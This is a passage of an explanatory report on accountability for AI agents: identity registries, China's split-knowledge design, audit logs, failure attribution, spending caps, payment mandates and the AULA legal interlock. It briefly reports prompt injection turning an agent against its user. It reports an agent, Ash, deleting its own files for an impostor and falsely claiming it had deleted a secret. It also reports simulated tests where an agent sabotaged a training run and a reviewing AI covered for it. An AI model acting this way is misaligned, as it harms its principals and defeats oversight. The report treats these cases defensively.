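The project has moved slowly since then. A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarizes the responses and still invites comments, with no closing date. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the US government's current name for AI.) Galluzzo's description of the talk, scheduled for 10 November, still called the demonstration "planned". The government has a similar problem with its own agents. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI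 Agents* (2026) reports that the intelligence official Doug Cossa said in August that federal agencies had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity.

### China's split between name and agent

China has built a national system for individuals as well as organisations. The most detailed description comes from Yifan He and colleagues, who are insiders. Yifan He is the founder and chief executive of Red Date Technology, which helped develop the platform and owns shares in the joint venture that operates it. The other writers work for state bodies with a role in the system. They are unusually frank about the system's weaknesses, but outsiders can't reproduce it or check much of the description.

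The paper appeared in July 2026, before the public launch, which its writers expected in the third quarter. It therefore can't confirm that the launch took place, and it has no figures on use or misuse. The writers promise to report later how often the authorities have traced an agent, but warn that some government figures may never become public.

He and colleagues call the design "split-knowledge binding", because one agency knows the person's name and another knows which agents the person has. Suppose a man in Shanghai wants to register a shopping agent. He opens an app from the State Information Center (SIC), a public institution under China's economic planning agency. The app sends him to the identity service of the Ministry of Public Security, which checks his face and his legal identity. The ministry sends SIC a reference number and confirmation that he is a real, verified person,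 but not his name. The number is always the same for this man at SIC, but any other organisation would get a different one. SIC then issues him a digital identifier, and he doesn't have to repeat the identity check for later agents.

Next he installs a connector from SIC on his computer or phone and links it to his identifier. His agent creates a pair of keys and registers the public one with SIC, which issues a credential linking that key to his identifier. China's internet registry gives the agent an address that looks like an email address. When the agent contacts a shop that requires proof, it presents a new one based on its credential. The shop learns that a verified person is behind the agent, but not who that person is, and keeps a record of the proof.

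If the agent defrauds the shop, a legal authority can trace the man in two steps. It compels SIC to hand over the agent's reference number, then compels the ministry's service to turn that number into a name. Only the legal authority can connect the name to the agent, because SIC never learns the name and the ministry never learns which agent was involved. For an agent that belongs to a company, a national register of organisations takes the ministry's place. He et al. say little about that route because company identities are largely public.

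A system like this also needs a rule for how often an agent must identify itself. If the agent does so once per session, the shop can show that the agent was connected when an order went through, but may have difficulty showing that the agent placed it. A proof with every call links each request to the agent, and a signature on every message provides even stronger evidence. More frequent proof also gives each shop a more detailed history of the agent's activity there. The Chinese system uses a proof per call at services that require one, while other services can accept calls without any. When the paper appeared, it was not yet confirmed whether agents would also sign individual messages.

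The split protects the man from shops and from a hacker or curious official at one of the agencies, but not from the state. Chinese authorities can lawfully compel both agencies, He and colleagues write, and no technical barrier stops an improper order that has the right authorisation. Each agency can keep a log of its own step, but no oversight body can currently combine the logs to review a whole trace. The system doesn't tell the man when someone has identified him. SIC can also see that all his agents belong to the same unnamed person, and it can cut them off if an authorised government agency formally requests it. The paper leaves open which agencies may make this request and how he could appeal.

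### Who should know the name

According to He and colleagues, companies that sell identity systems for agents generally assume that no agent should be anonymous. Identifying every agent would suit the carpenter best, because if her account history named the company behind the agent, she could write to that company the same day. Platforms could also ban a person who keeps causing trouble, whichever agent they use next.

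The drawback is that honest users would leave their names wherever their agents went. A personal agent might visit dozens of shops, clinics and news sites in a week, and each could sell or lose the record. Chan and colleagues warn that reduced anonymity can threaten people's safety and discourage whistleblowers.

Under escrow, a government or another party holds the name of an agent's owner and releases it only under set conditions. Chan and colleagues suggest a trusted intermediary, and compare it to an internet provider that identifies a customer during a criminal investigation. Where companies threaten people's privacy more than the state does, He and colleagues favour escrow, because shops then hold no names that they could sell or leak. Even so, an agent that books one household's appointments may reveal its owner through its activity.

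Much of the burden of escrow falls on victims. In the Chinese design, they can't find out for themselves who harmed them and must ask an authority to start a trace. He and colleagues defend this as a necessary tradeoff for keeping names away from companies. But a trace takes two official orders, which might cost more than a $900 claim is worth, and no authority would want to issue them for thousands of small disputes a day. Escrow also makes it harder for platforms to ban people, because a banned user can link a new agent and return unless the registry cuts off everything under that person's reference number.

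Security researchers have objected for decades to systems that give governments special access to private data, arguing that they create a single target for attackers, add complexity and set a precedent. He and colleagues answer the first objection well, because a thief who breaks into one agency gets only half of what is needed. They claim that their design partly answers the objection about complexity and admit that it does not answer the one about precedent.

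Escrow could instead be enforced mathematically, by splitting a key among several parties so that nobody could recover a name unless enough of them cooperated. He and colleagues accept that this resists abuse better than their own system, but they rejected it because it would mean rebuilding the national identity service. They also argue that the state would in practice appoint the key holders.

The European Union's digital identity wallet lets users hold their own credentials and choose what to reveal each time. He et al. object that a user can choose to reveal nothing. This seems overstated, since a shop can refuse to deal with an agent that reveals nothing. They argue more convincingly that people can't make this choice separately for each of an agent's thousands of decisions, and that nobody can trace a user who refuses to cooperate. For example, a fraudster who has proved only that he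 is over 18 has not revealed his name. They also note that a wallet credential carries the same signature from its issuer every time, so an issuer working with a shop could recognise it and track the user, even though EU law forbids this.

The dispute hardly matters for companies. A marketplace that moves other people's money has no good reason to hide, and its agents can carry its name openly. For personal agents, the answer should depend on what the agent is doing. Payment companies often have to verify their customers already, so it seems reasonable for them to know whose agent is paying, but a news site doesn't need to know whose agent is visiting. State escrow is hard to justify unless courts can and do refuse improper requests. He et al. set a similar condition and advise against escrow where it isn't met, but they decline to judge whether China meets it.

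All of this is harder across borders. He and colleagues predict that countries with strong legal protections will refuse tracing requests from countries without them, and that agents will increasingly deal with other agents under similar legal systems. They report that countries have no agreements yet to recognise each other's agent identities. If an agent registered in Shanghai took money from a carpenter in Leeds, she might have no practical way to get the name of the legal person behind it, even if both links were intact.

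### Where the links break

Tracing can work as designed and still lead to the wrong person. A fraudster may pay, threaten or trick somebody into passing the identity check and then use that person's credentials. He and colleagues expect a black market in verified identities, because other real-name systems have produced one. The Chinese system makes this easier because it checks identity only once per person, so one willing front person can register any number of agents. A fraudster can also use a shell company, which may be properly registered but own nothing. In both cases the victim gets a real name, but needs an ordinary investigation to find out who was behind it.

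Stolen credentials break the link between an action and the agent that took it. Many agents use API keys, which are long passwords for software, or tokens that work for whoever holds them. NIST warns that people often leave both unprotected in configuration files and logs. A token that expires within minutes is less useful to a thief, and some newer tokens work only if the sender also proves that it has a matching private key. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidance on keeping tokens away from attackers. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the guidance covers how to issue, verify and revoke tokens.

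Better tokens don't help if the attacker can control the agent without stealing its credentials. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or an email, and an agent that reads them may carry them out, signing the attacker's request with its own key. The credentials then correctly identify the agent and its principal, but not the attacker. Receiving services and agents also have to check more than a display name, which was all the impostor in Shapira and colleagues' study needed to take over Ash.

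Some agents will have no credentials. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose trained files are public, and run an agent on their own computer without telling a registry. Registration is voluntary even in the Chinese system. He and colleagues claim that SIC's connector prevents agents from bypassing the identity layer, but this can be true only of agents that use it. They also write that a person who never links an agent "is not responsible for it". This accurately describes the registry, but it would be a strange legal rule, because the people with the worst intentions could avoid responsibility by not registering.

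The best way to discourage unregistered agents is probably to deny them access to services. If payment companies and large marketplaces refuse requests from agents without credentials, most people with an honest purpose will get credentials for theirs. But a service can only refuse agents it recognises, and an agent that logs in with its user's password can look just like the user. Chan and colleagues note that tests meant to separate people from machines tend to be unreliable, and that requiring IDs from all software may be infeasible. An agent also doesn't need a payment company's permission to send the carpenter a fraudulent email. Investigators have to handle that kind of harm with the evidence they would use against any other anonymous sender.

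Sub-agents create a smaller problem that will come up more often. In the Chinese system, sub-agents that share their parent's connector also share its keys, so their signatures look identical. A trace still reaches the right principal but can't show which agent acted. Chan and colleagues would use agent IDs to link each sub-agent to the agent that created it.

In the carpenter's case, the search and payment sub-agents belong to different companies, so they would probably have their own keys. If the marketplace had built all three agents itself and given them one key, she could identify the marketplace from the signature, but the marketplace's engineers couldn't tell from it which agent to repair. Even with separate keys, the signatures wouldn't show why the search sub-agent had picked her order.

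## Recording what agents do and tracing who caused a failure

The search sub-agent may have received only the shopper's surname, in which case the marketplace's agent gave it too little to work with. Or it may have received the correct order number and ignored it, which would be the search company's fault. Either way, the carpenter sees only that $900 is missing. Conventional programs often stop with an error message where something goes wrong, but *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that an agent can fail silently, and that the effects of an early bad decision may appear only many steps later. An investigator needs a record from the time of the payment to tell which explanation is correct.

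### What a usable record contains

The record of the refund should start with the shopper's message and the permission then in force, which allowed refunds of up to $1,000. It should include everything each agent received before it acted, every tool call and its result, and every hand-off between agents. It should end with the outcome, in this case $900 leaving the wrong balance.

For *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected similar records from 220 failed runs of three agent systems. They put software between the agents and the language model to copy every request and response, along with the tool calls, without changing the agents. For each step, the record gives the acting agent's name, its full input, its output and, where available, the tool's name, arguments, result and status. It also describes the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's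 design. Because the record is meant for debugging, it has no separate field for permissions. Settling a dispute about money requires one, since an engineer may change the limit the day after an incident.

Logs that keep only what the agents wrote leave out the inputs. Chen and colleagues examined an earlier collection of 184 such logs and concluded that developers couldn't reliably trace the failure in at least 21% of them. They also gave an AI investigator their own records and the correct answer to each task. It named the responsible agent in 66% of cases and the exact step in 30%. Without the inputs and the general description of the system, those figures fell to 54% and 17%.

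### Why the agent's own explanation is weaker evidence

The marketplace can ask its agent why it took the carpenter's money, but the explanation may be wrong. Cranefield and Oren distinguish a steward's financial accounts, which an auditor can check against clear standards, from a politician's account of a decision, which is a story meant to justify it. An agent's explanation is closer to the politician's, because a language model writes it after the event from whatever text it still has, and nothing guarantees that it describes the computation that led to the payment. Ash, the agent in Shapira and colleagues' study, wrongly reported that it had deleted a secret.

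Software outside the agent copies each request as it passes, so the record doesn't depend on what the agent later writes. This works only if the agent can't access the stored copies. The agent Ash deleted its own memory files when an impostor asked it to, and an agent with the same access to its logs could delete those too.

Many agents also write out their reasoning before they act, and this text is worth keeping. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) asked three language models to find the faulty step in 311 logs. The models succeeded in 56% to 59% of cases, but their accuracy fell by more than 40 percentage points when the agent's reasoning was removed. However, researchers had planted the errors by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt, which may have made the reasoning unusually revealing. An investigator can use the reasoning to decide where to look, but has to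 confirm the fault by checking the tool calls.

### Who should hold the record

The marketplace, the search company and the payment company would each normally log their own systems. Each might have to pay the carpenter, so each has a motive to delete any entry that suggests it was at fault. The carpenter's only record is her account history.

A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. A hash function turns a text into a short code, and changing a single character gives a completely different code. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If somebody at the search company later alters the order number in one entry, that entry's hash no longer matches the one in the next entry. The company could recalculate every later hash to hide the change, so it should regularly give its latest hash to an outsider, such as an auditor. The outsider learns nothing about the contents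 but can prove that somebody has rewritten the log. A hash chain can't detect an entry that was false when the company wrote it, or an event that the company never logged.

The risk of gaps in the record grows with the length of the delegation chain. Suppose a task passes through ten hand-offs, and the companies record each one correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that an investigator can rebuild the whole chain is then 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. To raise that to 95%, the companies would have to record each hand-off correctly about 99.5% of the time.

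Real gaps are probably correlated, because a company with a badly configured log loses many entries at once. The investigator would succeed 95% of the time if all ten hand-offs were always recorded or lost together, and 50% of the time if no two gaps ever occurred in the same chain.

An easy improvement is for the sender and the receiver to each keep a copy. If each loses its copy 5% of the time, independently, both copies of a hand-off are missing only 0.25% of the time, and the investigator can rebuild the chain of ten hand-offs in about 97.5% of cases. A second copy also makes tampering harder, since one company can't change the other's. But when the copies contradict each other, the investigator knows only that one of them is wrong.

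### Explicit provenance

In the May 2026 position paper *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, Hu, Huang and colleagues call for records from which someone could calculate each party's responsibility. Provenance means a documented history of how an outcome came about. They set three requirements. Quantifiability means that the system measures how much each component, and the party behind it, contributed to the harm. Traceability means that verified records of what happened, and of what each party knew, support that measurement. The ability to intervene means that the system produces this information while the agent is running, early enough for someone to stop it.

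A party's causal contribution is the probability of the harm given what everyone did, minus the probability if that party's relevant decisions were removed and everything else stayed the same. Suppose engineers rerun the refund 100 times and the money comes from the wrong seller in 80 of them. If they make the marketplace's agent check the order number, this happens in 5 of 100 runs, so the marketplace's contribution is 0.75. If they instead correct the search company's match, it never happens, so the search company's contribution is 0.80.

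These numbers add up to more than 1 because either correction would prevent most of the wrong payments. Hu and colleagues therefore convert contributions into shares that add up to 1. A party's share is proportional to its contribution if a reasonably informed party in its role could have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. Institutions that could have closed the gap but failed to, such as standards bodies, bear the rest.

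If both companies could have foreseen the mix-up, they bear responsibility in the ratio 75 to 80. But the formulas don't determine how much responsibility is left for institutions. Shares of 48% and 52% satisfy them, and so do shares of 24% and 26%, which leave half for institutions. Someone would have to choose between these on other grounds, and the choice would matter a lot to the carpenter if only the companies can pay her.

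Hu and colleagues divide the work into four layers. In the design layer, developers document which components depend on which others and who is behind each one. The engineering layer covers the records and the monitoring of live runs. In the deployment layer, people decide what each party should have foreseen and what its duties are, because software can't settle those questions. The experience layer deals with harm that builds up over many interactions. For example, an agent might gradually narrow its user's choices without any single step looking harmful.

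The paper's preliminary experiments cover part of the engineering layer. The researchers trained monitors to read a run step by step and estimate the risk that it was about to fail. On four sets of agent tasks, all the trained monitors did much better than chance. The researchers also simplified one type of monitor into a small number of states that a human auditor can read. In tests on websites, the state for a badly chosen search query had a failure risk of 0.51, compared with 0.04 for a search that fitted the task. Agents reached the riskier state a quarter of the way through the run on average. The gap was smaller in customer-service conversations, where the riskiest state had a risk of 0.36, compared with 0.03 for greeting the customer and looking up the account. One of the three warning states in those conversations was based on only 31 observations.

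A monitor like this could pause a suspicious refund before the money moves. It predicts failure but doesn't measure anyone's contribution to it, because the researchers didn't rerun the task without one party's decisions. They link the bad search query to a developer who failed to limit what the agent could search for, but that is an interpretation. The risk score would have been the same if the user had worded the task badly.

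### Causes and blame

Suppose complete logs show that the search sub-agent returned the wrong order, the marketplace's agent accepted it and the payment sub-agent paid. Which of them caused the failure still depends on how we define "cause". Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, choose the earliest "decisive error", a mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Here, that is the search sub-agent's wrong match. Chen and colleagues choose the point at which failure became inevitable. If the marketplace's agent was supposed to check the order, the mistake was still recoverable until it skipped the check, so they would name the marketplace's agent.

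Under the "Downstream Principle" in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026), whoever receives a result is responsible for accepting it, because they could have refused. The marketplace's agent is therefore responsible for acting on a bad match, however bad the match was, and the agent's owner is ultimately responsible for the agent. The principle works for the marketplace, but less well for people who can't judge what they receive, such as the user of a personal agent. Burgess gives that user the final responsibility for using the service at all. The carpenter is furthest downstream and had no chance to refuse.

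Engineers have good reason to look for the earliest error, because correcting it may prevent everything that followed. A court has to ask questions like who could have foreseen the mix-up and who had agreed to check. If the search company had warned that its matches were unreliable, its software would still have made the first mistake, but most people would blame the marketplace for paying without checking. Burgess expects that tracing causes will rarely lead to a single culprit and will usually end in a compromise between several parties.

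### How well software finds the faulty step

Finding the decisive error by hand is slow. Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failure logs from 127 systems of cooperating agents for their 2025 dataset, Who&When. Three experts spent 84 hours on the logs, or about 27 minutes each, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their answers. The researchers then had language models look for the error by reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly narrowing it to the half that seemed to contain the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the step. Naming the agent is easier because one agent may take many steps, so a guess at the wrong step can still name the right agent.

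Accuracy has improved a lot since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to map which steps used information from earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one log, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings and a second agent overlooked a film in it, so the final answer was five instead of six. The table was correct, so the method traced the error to the second agent's comparison. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) also traces how errors spread, and looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress.

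Others train specialised models on labelled failures, including Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *ReCast* and Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) in *RecordRoute*. Both papers also used Who&When Pro, a newer and much larger dataset in which researchers planted an error at one step and let the run continue.

| Failures | Tested by | Correct agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (Who&When), 2025 | Zhang and colleagues | 53.5% | 14.2% |
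| Natural (Who&When) | Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Natural (Who&When, 58 logs from a hand-built system) | Liao and colleagues | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Natural (Chen and colleagues' records) | Duan and colleagues | not tested | 27.1% |
| Planted (Who&When Pro, sample) | Deng and colleagues | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Planted (Who&When Pro) | Duan and colleagues | 85.1% | 88.5% |
| Planted (Who&When Pro, test portion) | Jin and colleagues | not reported | 91.4% |

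The tests differ in their logs and conditions, so small differences between rows mean little, but the gap between planted and natural failures is too large to dismiss. Duan and colleagues' system falls from 88.5% on planted failures to 27.1% on natural ones. Jin and colleagues' system falls from 91.4% to 45.4% on one part of Who&When and 33.3% on the other.

Xu and Gao found a likely reason. Planted errors can be recognisable without any understanding of what went wrong. In two of the agent systems in Who&When Pro, a simple word-based classifier that looked at each step in isolation found 95% to 100% of the errors. In one of the two, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped at the planted error. Models trained on those logs scored nearly 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error.

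Trained tools may also work poorly on unfamiliar agents. When Duan and colleagues tested their tool on agent software absent from its training data, it found 49.0% of the planted errors overall. Always choosing the last step would have found 49.4%.

For natural failures, the best of these tools finds the exact step at fault about half the time. On another set of natural failures, Duan and colleagues' method ranked the fault first in 37% of cases and among the top three in 78%. These results are good enough to help an engineer decide where to start reading, but not to decide who owes the carpenter $900. Her case is also harder because these tools start with a complete log of a single system, while the records of her case are spread over three companies.

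### When no single agent made a mistake

Some failures have no faulty step. Suppose the search and payment sub-agents both do what their documentation promises, and the marketplace's agent follows its instructions. Whoever wrote those instructions assumed that the search returns only confirmed matches, but it returns the closest match, so the agents together take money from a stranger. Such cases may be common. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* cites a study of more than 1,600 logs which found that poor coordination and system design do as much harm as the errors of individual models.

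Searching for a decisive error gives an arbitrary answer here. Changing any of the three agents would have prevented the payment, and the rule of choosing the earliest step would pick the search sub-agent only because it acted first. Hu and colleagues' measure has a different problem when two errors would each have been enough to cause the harm. Removing only one of them changes nothing, so both parties get a contribution of zero and institutions get all the responsibility.

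The proposed remedy is to test every set of components that might be active together before deployment. For an agent with 20 tools, a company could test all 190 pairs, but testing all of the more than one million possible combinations is impractical. It is more realistic to test the most common combinations and those that can move money, and to make one party answer for the combination as a whole. The deployer is the obvious candidate when it chose the components, but less so when an agent finds its own sub-agents while running.

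### What records cost

Storage is probably the smallest cost. If 10 million agents each perform 20 actions a day and a full record of each action takes 100 kilobytes, the records grow by 20 terabytes a day. That is a lot for one company, but less than a gigabyte per agent per year. Building and checking the logging systems costs more, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge the objection that this expense favours large firms. They reply that a lack of trust is what holds agents back, and that good records would help to build trust. Even if they are right, a small developer has to pay for the records before it sees any benefit.

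Privacy is harder to protect, because the inputs investigators need most are also the most sensitive part of the record. A personal agent that moves a dentist's appointment may read months of email to find the original booking. A full record would copy all of that email, and anyone who stole the log would get it. One way to limit the damage is to keep the contents with the user and put only their hashes in the chain. The user can later delete the contents without breaking the chain, but this also destroys the evidence. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep logs, but a rule like that also has to specify how much each entry contains and how long it is kept.

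The search company's prompts and matching rules may be the secrets its competitors would most like to see, but Chen and colleagues' results suggest that withholding this kind of information makes the faulty step much harder to find. An independent examiner could read the logs in confidence and tell the carpenter only what went wrong. For a $900 claim, though, the fee could easily exceed the loss, unless the companies had agreed in advance to share the cost.

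## Limits on authority that the system itself enforces

Tracing a wrong payment can cost more than the $900 in dispute, so it makes sense to prevent the payment. Suppose the carpenter sets up an agent of her own to buy timber and wants it to spend no more than $600 a month. She can write that limit in its instructions. The agent will probably comply, but it may misread an invoice, lose track of the limit during a long task, or follow a different instruction hidden in a web page. She can instead give it a prepaid card and top the balance up to $600 each month. The card company then declines any purchase above the balance, even if the agent makes one of these mistakes.

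The card turns a duty into a limit on what the agent can do. Such a limit can block a breach, as the card does, reverse one, or make somebody pay for it. A bank that holds large transfers for a day can cancel a wrong one. A timber yard can keep a $50 deposit if the agent cancels an order after the yard has cut the boards. These limits work even though the agent has nothing to lose. But someone has to choose each limit in advance, and someone other than the agent has to apply it.

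### Permissions and spending caps

The carpenter might let her agent read messages from two timber yards and place orders with them, but not delete mail or change her bank details. She sets these permissions, and her email provider, the yards and her bank enforce them by rejecting any other request. Giving each permission an expiry date protects her if she forgets to withdraw it. Narrow permissions would have helped the owner of Ash, the agent in Shapira and colleagues' study. Ash could run any command on its machine, and it wiped its own email setup.

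A permission covers a type of action, so it doesn't stop a bad action of that type. An agent allowed to order oak can still order the wrong oak. Permissions also tend to grow. After six months the carpenter may have added a third yard, a second card and access to her accounts. DeBardeleben recommends auditing the whole sequence of changes, because an agent's reach can expand through steps that each look reasonable.

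Spending caps limit the damage an agent can do within a permission. The owner sets the cap, and the bank or card company enforces it. A cap on each purchase doesn't by itself limit the total, so with a $200 cap per purchase, 50 mistaken orders could cost the carpenter $10,000. If her card has a monthly cap of $600, she can't lose more than that through it each month.

The marketplace's limit of $1,000 per refund had this weakness, and it didn't restrict whose money the agent could take. A cap also doesn't prevent harm that costs the owner no money, such as sending a customer's address to the wrong supplier. And it will sometimes block a purchase the owner wants, like a $750 slab for a dining table.

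### Signed payment mandates

A card company can see that a timber yard charged $180, but not whether the carpenter wanted oak or pine. Merchants, card issuers and card networks don't routinely exchange information about what a consumer has authorised an agent to do, as PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) points out. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the specification of an open standard for purchases by agents, addresses this with mandates, which are signed digital statements of what an agent may buy or how it may pay.

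Suppose the carpenter wants the agent to buy oak while she is at work. She approves the conditions: oak boards from either of two yards, for up to $200, by Friday. The approval screen runs on ordinary code, without a language model. AP2 calls the resulting mandate "open" because she hasn't yet seen a particular order. One part of the mandate covers the goods, and another covers the payment, including her budget and the cards the agent may use. Both parts contain the agent's public key, which ties them to that agent.

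When the agent has found suitable boards, the yard signs a statement of the exact order and price. The agent then signs "closed" mandates for that order and presents them with the carpenter's open ones. The yard checks the goods against her conditions, and the payment companies check the payment. Both must use ordinary code for these checks, even if a language model handles the rest of the conversation. If a check fails, the agent gets a signed rejection. The yard needn't learn the carpenter's budget, which might lead it to raise its price to match.

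The user sets the limits, and the seller and payment companies enforce them. But the limits can include only conditions that a program can evaluate. Anyone who adds a new type of condition to AP2 has to specify how to check it, which is easy for "under $200" but hard for "good value". A mandate also proves only what the carpenter signed, which may differ from what she meant.

One of AP2's safeguards is closer to an instruction than to a card limit, because it relies on the shopping agent to comply. The agent must not present a second set of open mandates until it has received a rejection of the first, so that it can't approve several orders under one permission. A payment company that wants to be sure that agents comply should keep its own record of which mandates they have used.

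The specification also doesn't cover how one shopping agent can delegate mandates to another, so it doesn't yet cover chains like the marketplace's. It describes how to verify mandates and receipts as evidence in a dispute, but doesn't define how to resolve the dispute or how long companies must keep the evidence. According to AP2, the FIDO Alliance will continue the core work. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for payment cards, has released its own draft framework for comment.

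### Separate approval

The carpenter could also divide the job. One agent proposes an order, and a second program compares it with her cutting list and the timber she has in stock. A third pays, but only for orders the second has approved. The system's designer sets this division, and the system enforces it by never giving the proposing agent the means of payment.

DeBardeleben describes a similar arrangement for scientific computing. One component proposes a change to a simulation, and a critic examines the change and the evidence for it. A gate holds sensitive changes for further approval, and the component that carries out changes can work only in a restricted area. Later, an auditor reviews the record for signs such as checks becoming gradually weaker.

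An agent that reviews another agent's work needs a different task or different information, because a second copy of the same model with the same prompt may repeat the mistake. At Los Alamos, software called URSA gives one task to several agents, has them make their first attempts separately and then has them review one another's work. The agents can run on models from different companies, which reduces the dependence on any one model, but DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos, warns that models trained on similar data share many faults.

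A reviewer may also side with the agent it reviews. In simulated tests by Anthropic, which DeBardeleben cites, an agent sabotaged a training run it opposed. The AI model that reviewed the record declined to report this because it shared the agent's objection. The carpenter is more likely to face an ordinary failure, such as an error in her stock list that leads both programs to approve timber she doesn't need. She could check the larger orders herself, though human sign-off also has weaknesses.

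### Actions that can be staged or undone

Some mistakes become obvious only after approval, so a delay before an order takes effect leaves time to catch them. The carpenter can have the agent prepare orders overnight and release them in the morning, with a delay that she sets and her payment program enforces. The yard can also hold each order for a day before cutting, but then she depends on the yard. Most reversals need the cooperation of whoever received the order or the money, so an owner can't make her agent's actions reversible on her own.

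Some actions can't be undone, such as cutting a board or letting a competitor read a confidential email. Others can be only partly undone. If the payment company returned the $900 to the carpenter, she still wouldn't have the delivery that the timber yard cancelled when her payment bounced.

Reversals also move costs to other people. If the yard had to accept every cancellation for free, the carpenter would have less reason to supervise her agent. A cancellation fee would restore some of that incentive. DeBardeleben adds that companies should test whether their rollback procedures still work under stress, since an untested procedure may fail when needed.

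### Revocation in use

If the agent starts ordering timber by the truckload, the carpenter needs to withdraw its permissions. The timber yards and payment companies have to enforce her decision, and they may not all learn of it at once.

Suppose a fault makes the agent order $150 of boards every minute, and the yard checks for withdrawn credentials every ten minutes. The yard could accept ten orders worth $1,500 after she revokes the agent's credential, but a card with its full $600 available would cover only four of them. A cap therefore limits the loss from a slow revocation, and so does a credential that expires within minutes.

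The stop control has to be outside the agent, as DeBardeleben recommends, so that it works even when the agent fails. Revoking an agent's authority doesn't cancel its earlier orders, and stopping it halfway through a job can cause problems, such as leaving a carpenter with table legs but no top.

### Matching authority to harm

These controls take time and money, so nobody will apply all of them to everything. DeBardeleben's "structural trust" is a rule for choosing among them. He defines trust as a willingness to delegate under uncertainty once somebody has assessed and bounded the risk. The more harm an action can do and the harder it is to undo, the less freedom he would give an agent to take it alone. He also considers how uncertain the action is and how likely the institution is to notice a failure.

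Applied to the carpenter's agent, the rule might give these results:

| Action | What could go wrong | Can she undo it? | The agent's authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare prices | It overlooks a better offer | There is nothing to undo | Acts alone |
| Order $150 of standard boards | The wrong boards arrive | Yes, by returning them | Acts alone within the monthly cap |
| Order $550 of oak cut to size | The oak is useless to her | No | Needs her approval |
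| Change the bank account to which she pays a supplier | Months of payments go to a stranger | Perhaps not | No access |

A $600 monthly cap alone would allow either timber order, but not both in the same month. The rule treats them differently mainly because the yard will take back standard boards but not cut ones.

DeBardeleben argues that controls should depend on the task's risk rather than the model's capability. He suggests that a less capable model that can only place work in a queue for review may be safer than a stronger one with direct access and poor logs. He also argues that the system should refuse an action when it is unclear whether it is authorised, though he admits this will sometimes be annoying.

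He also acknowledges the force of the objection that this is ordinary operational safety under a new name. The similarity may be an advantage, because companies already know how to restrict access and introduce changes in stages. But he argues for the rule without testing it, and gives no thresholds or method for weighing a small irreversible harm against a large reversible one.

The bigger problem is that the deployer assesses the risk. DeBardeleben acknowledges that structural trust can't make up for a badly underestimated risk. The marketplace could reasonably have regarded a refund as small and easy to reverse, because for the marketplace it was, but the carpenter lost a delivery. Harm to outsiders is the harm a deployer has the least reason to count, so the rule works properly only if someone makes the deployer count it.

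### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

A yard that receives an order from someone else's agent can't tell from the agent's internal controls what the agent may promise on its owner's behalf. An agent can use only websites its owner has approved and still order more than it has authority to buy. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which tries to address this problem by combining the controls above with contracts that a court could enforce.

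The carpenter would first enter her agent in an independent register run or accredited by a government. The public entry would show that an identified legal person is responsible for the agent and whether anyone has revoked it. It would not show her name, which the registrar would hold and disclose as the law provides.

Next she would sign a mandate that sets out what the agent may do, when it must ask her, and how to shut it down. Blycha and colleagues compare this to an employment contract, which an agent can't enter into itself. She and the timber yard would also sign a contract about dealings between their agents. Both documents would have clauses in ordinary language and clauses that software can evaluate.

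Software called a "legal interlock" would check each of the agent's acts against these documents before the agent carried it out. The interlock could allow the act, deny it, send it to a responsible person, or forward it to a system with information the interlock lacks. The yard's interlock would run its own check. Both interlocks would sign a record of the result and the contract version they had applied. A mismatch would count against both parties until they resolved it under the contract.

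For most acts, the two records are compared only afterwards. For important ones, such as payments above a set amount, the contract could require each interlock to supply part of a split credential, much as a bank may require two signatures on a large cheque. A sub-agent could never receive more authority than the agent that delegated to it.

In the paper's sample exchange, an agent may spend up to A$50,000 on data licences until the end of 2026, and asks to spend A$12,000. The other company's system checks eight things, including whether the agent is on the register, whether the purchase falls within its authority, and whether anyone has revoked that authority. It then allows the purchase.

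AULA also has what Blycha and colleagues call a "legal kill switch". The carpenter could trigger it, as could a breach of certain clauses or an unauthorised attempt by the agent to copy itself. It would end the agent's authority and that of every sub-agent whose authority derived from it. The yard would refuse further orders once notified or, at the latest, when the agent's credential expired. Where a sudden stop would be too disruptive, the system could reduce the agent's powers in stages.

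If the carpenter has led a yard to believe that the agent may buy for her, she can remain bound by its orders after she revokes its authority, as long as the yard deals in good faith and doesn't know about the revocation. An ordinary off switch doesn't address this problem, but AULA would record when news of the revocation reached each yard. This would shorten the period in which she remains bound and make it easier to prove. Whether an entry in the register counts as notice to businesses that have no contract with her would depend on legislation.

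### Evidence and commercial interests

Nobody has yet shown that AULA reduces harm. Blycha and colleagues say the system would prevent several failures of cooperating agents "by construction" among registered agents, but they concede that these are design claims, which need a formal specification and an account of the attacks the system must withstand. They have not published measurements of how much delay the checks add. The protocol agents would use to present their authority to one another exists only in outline.

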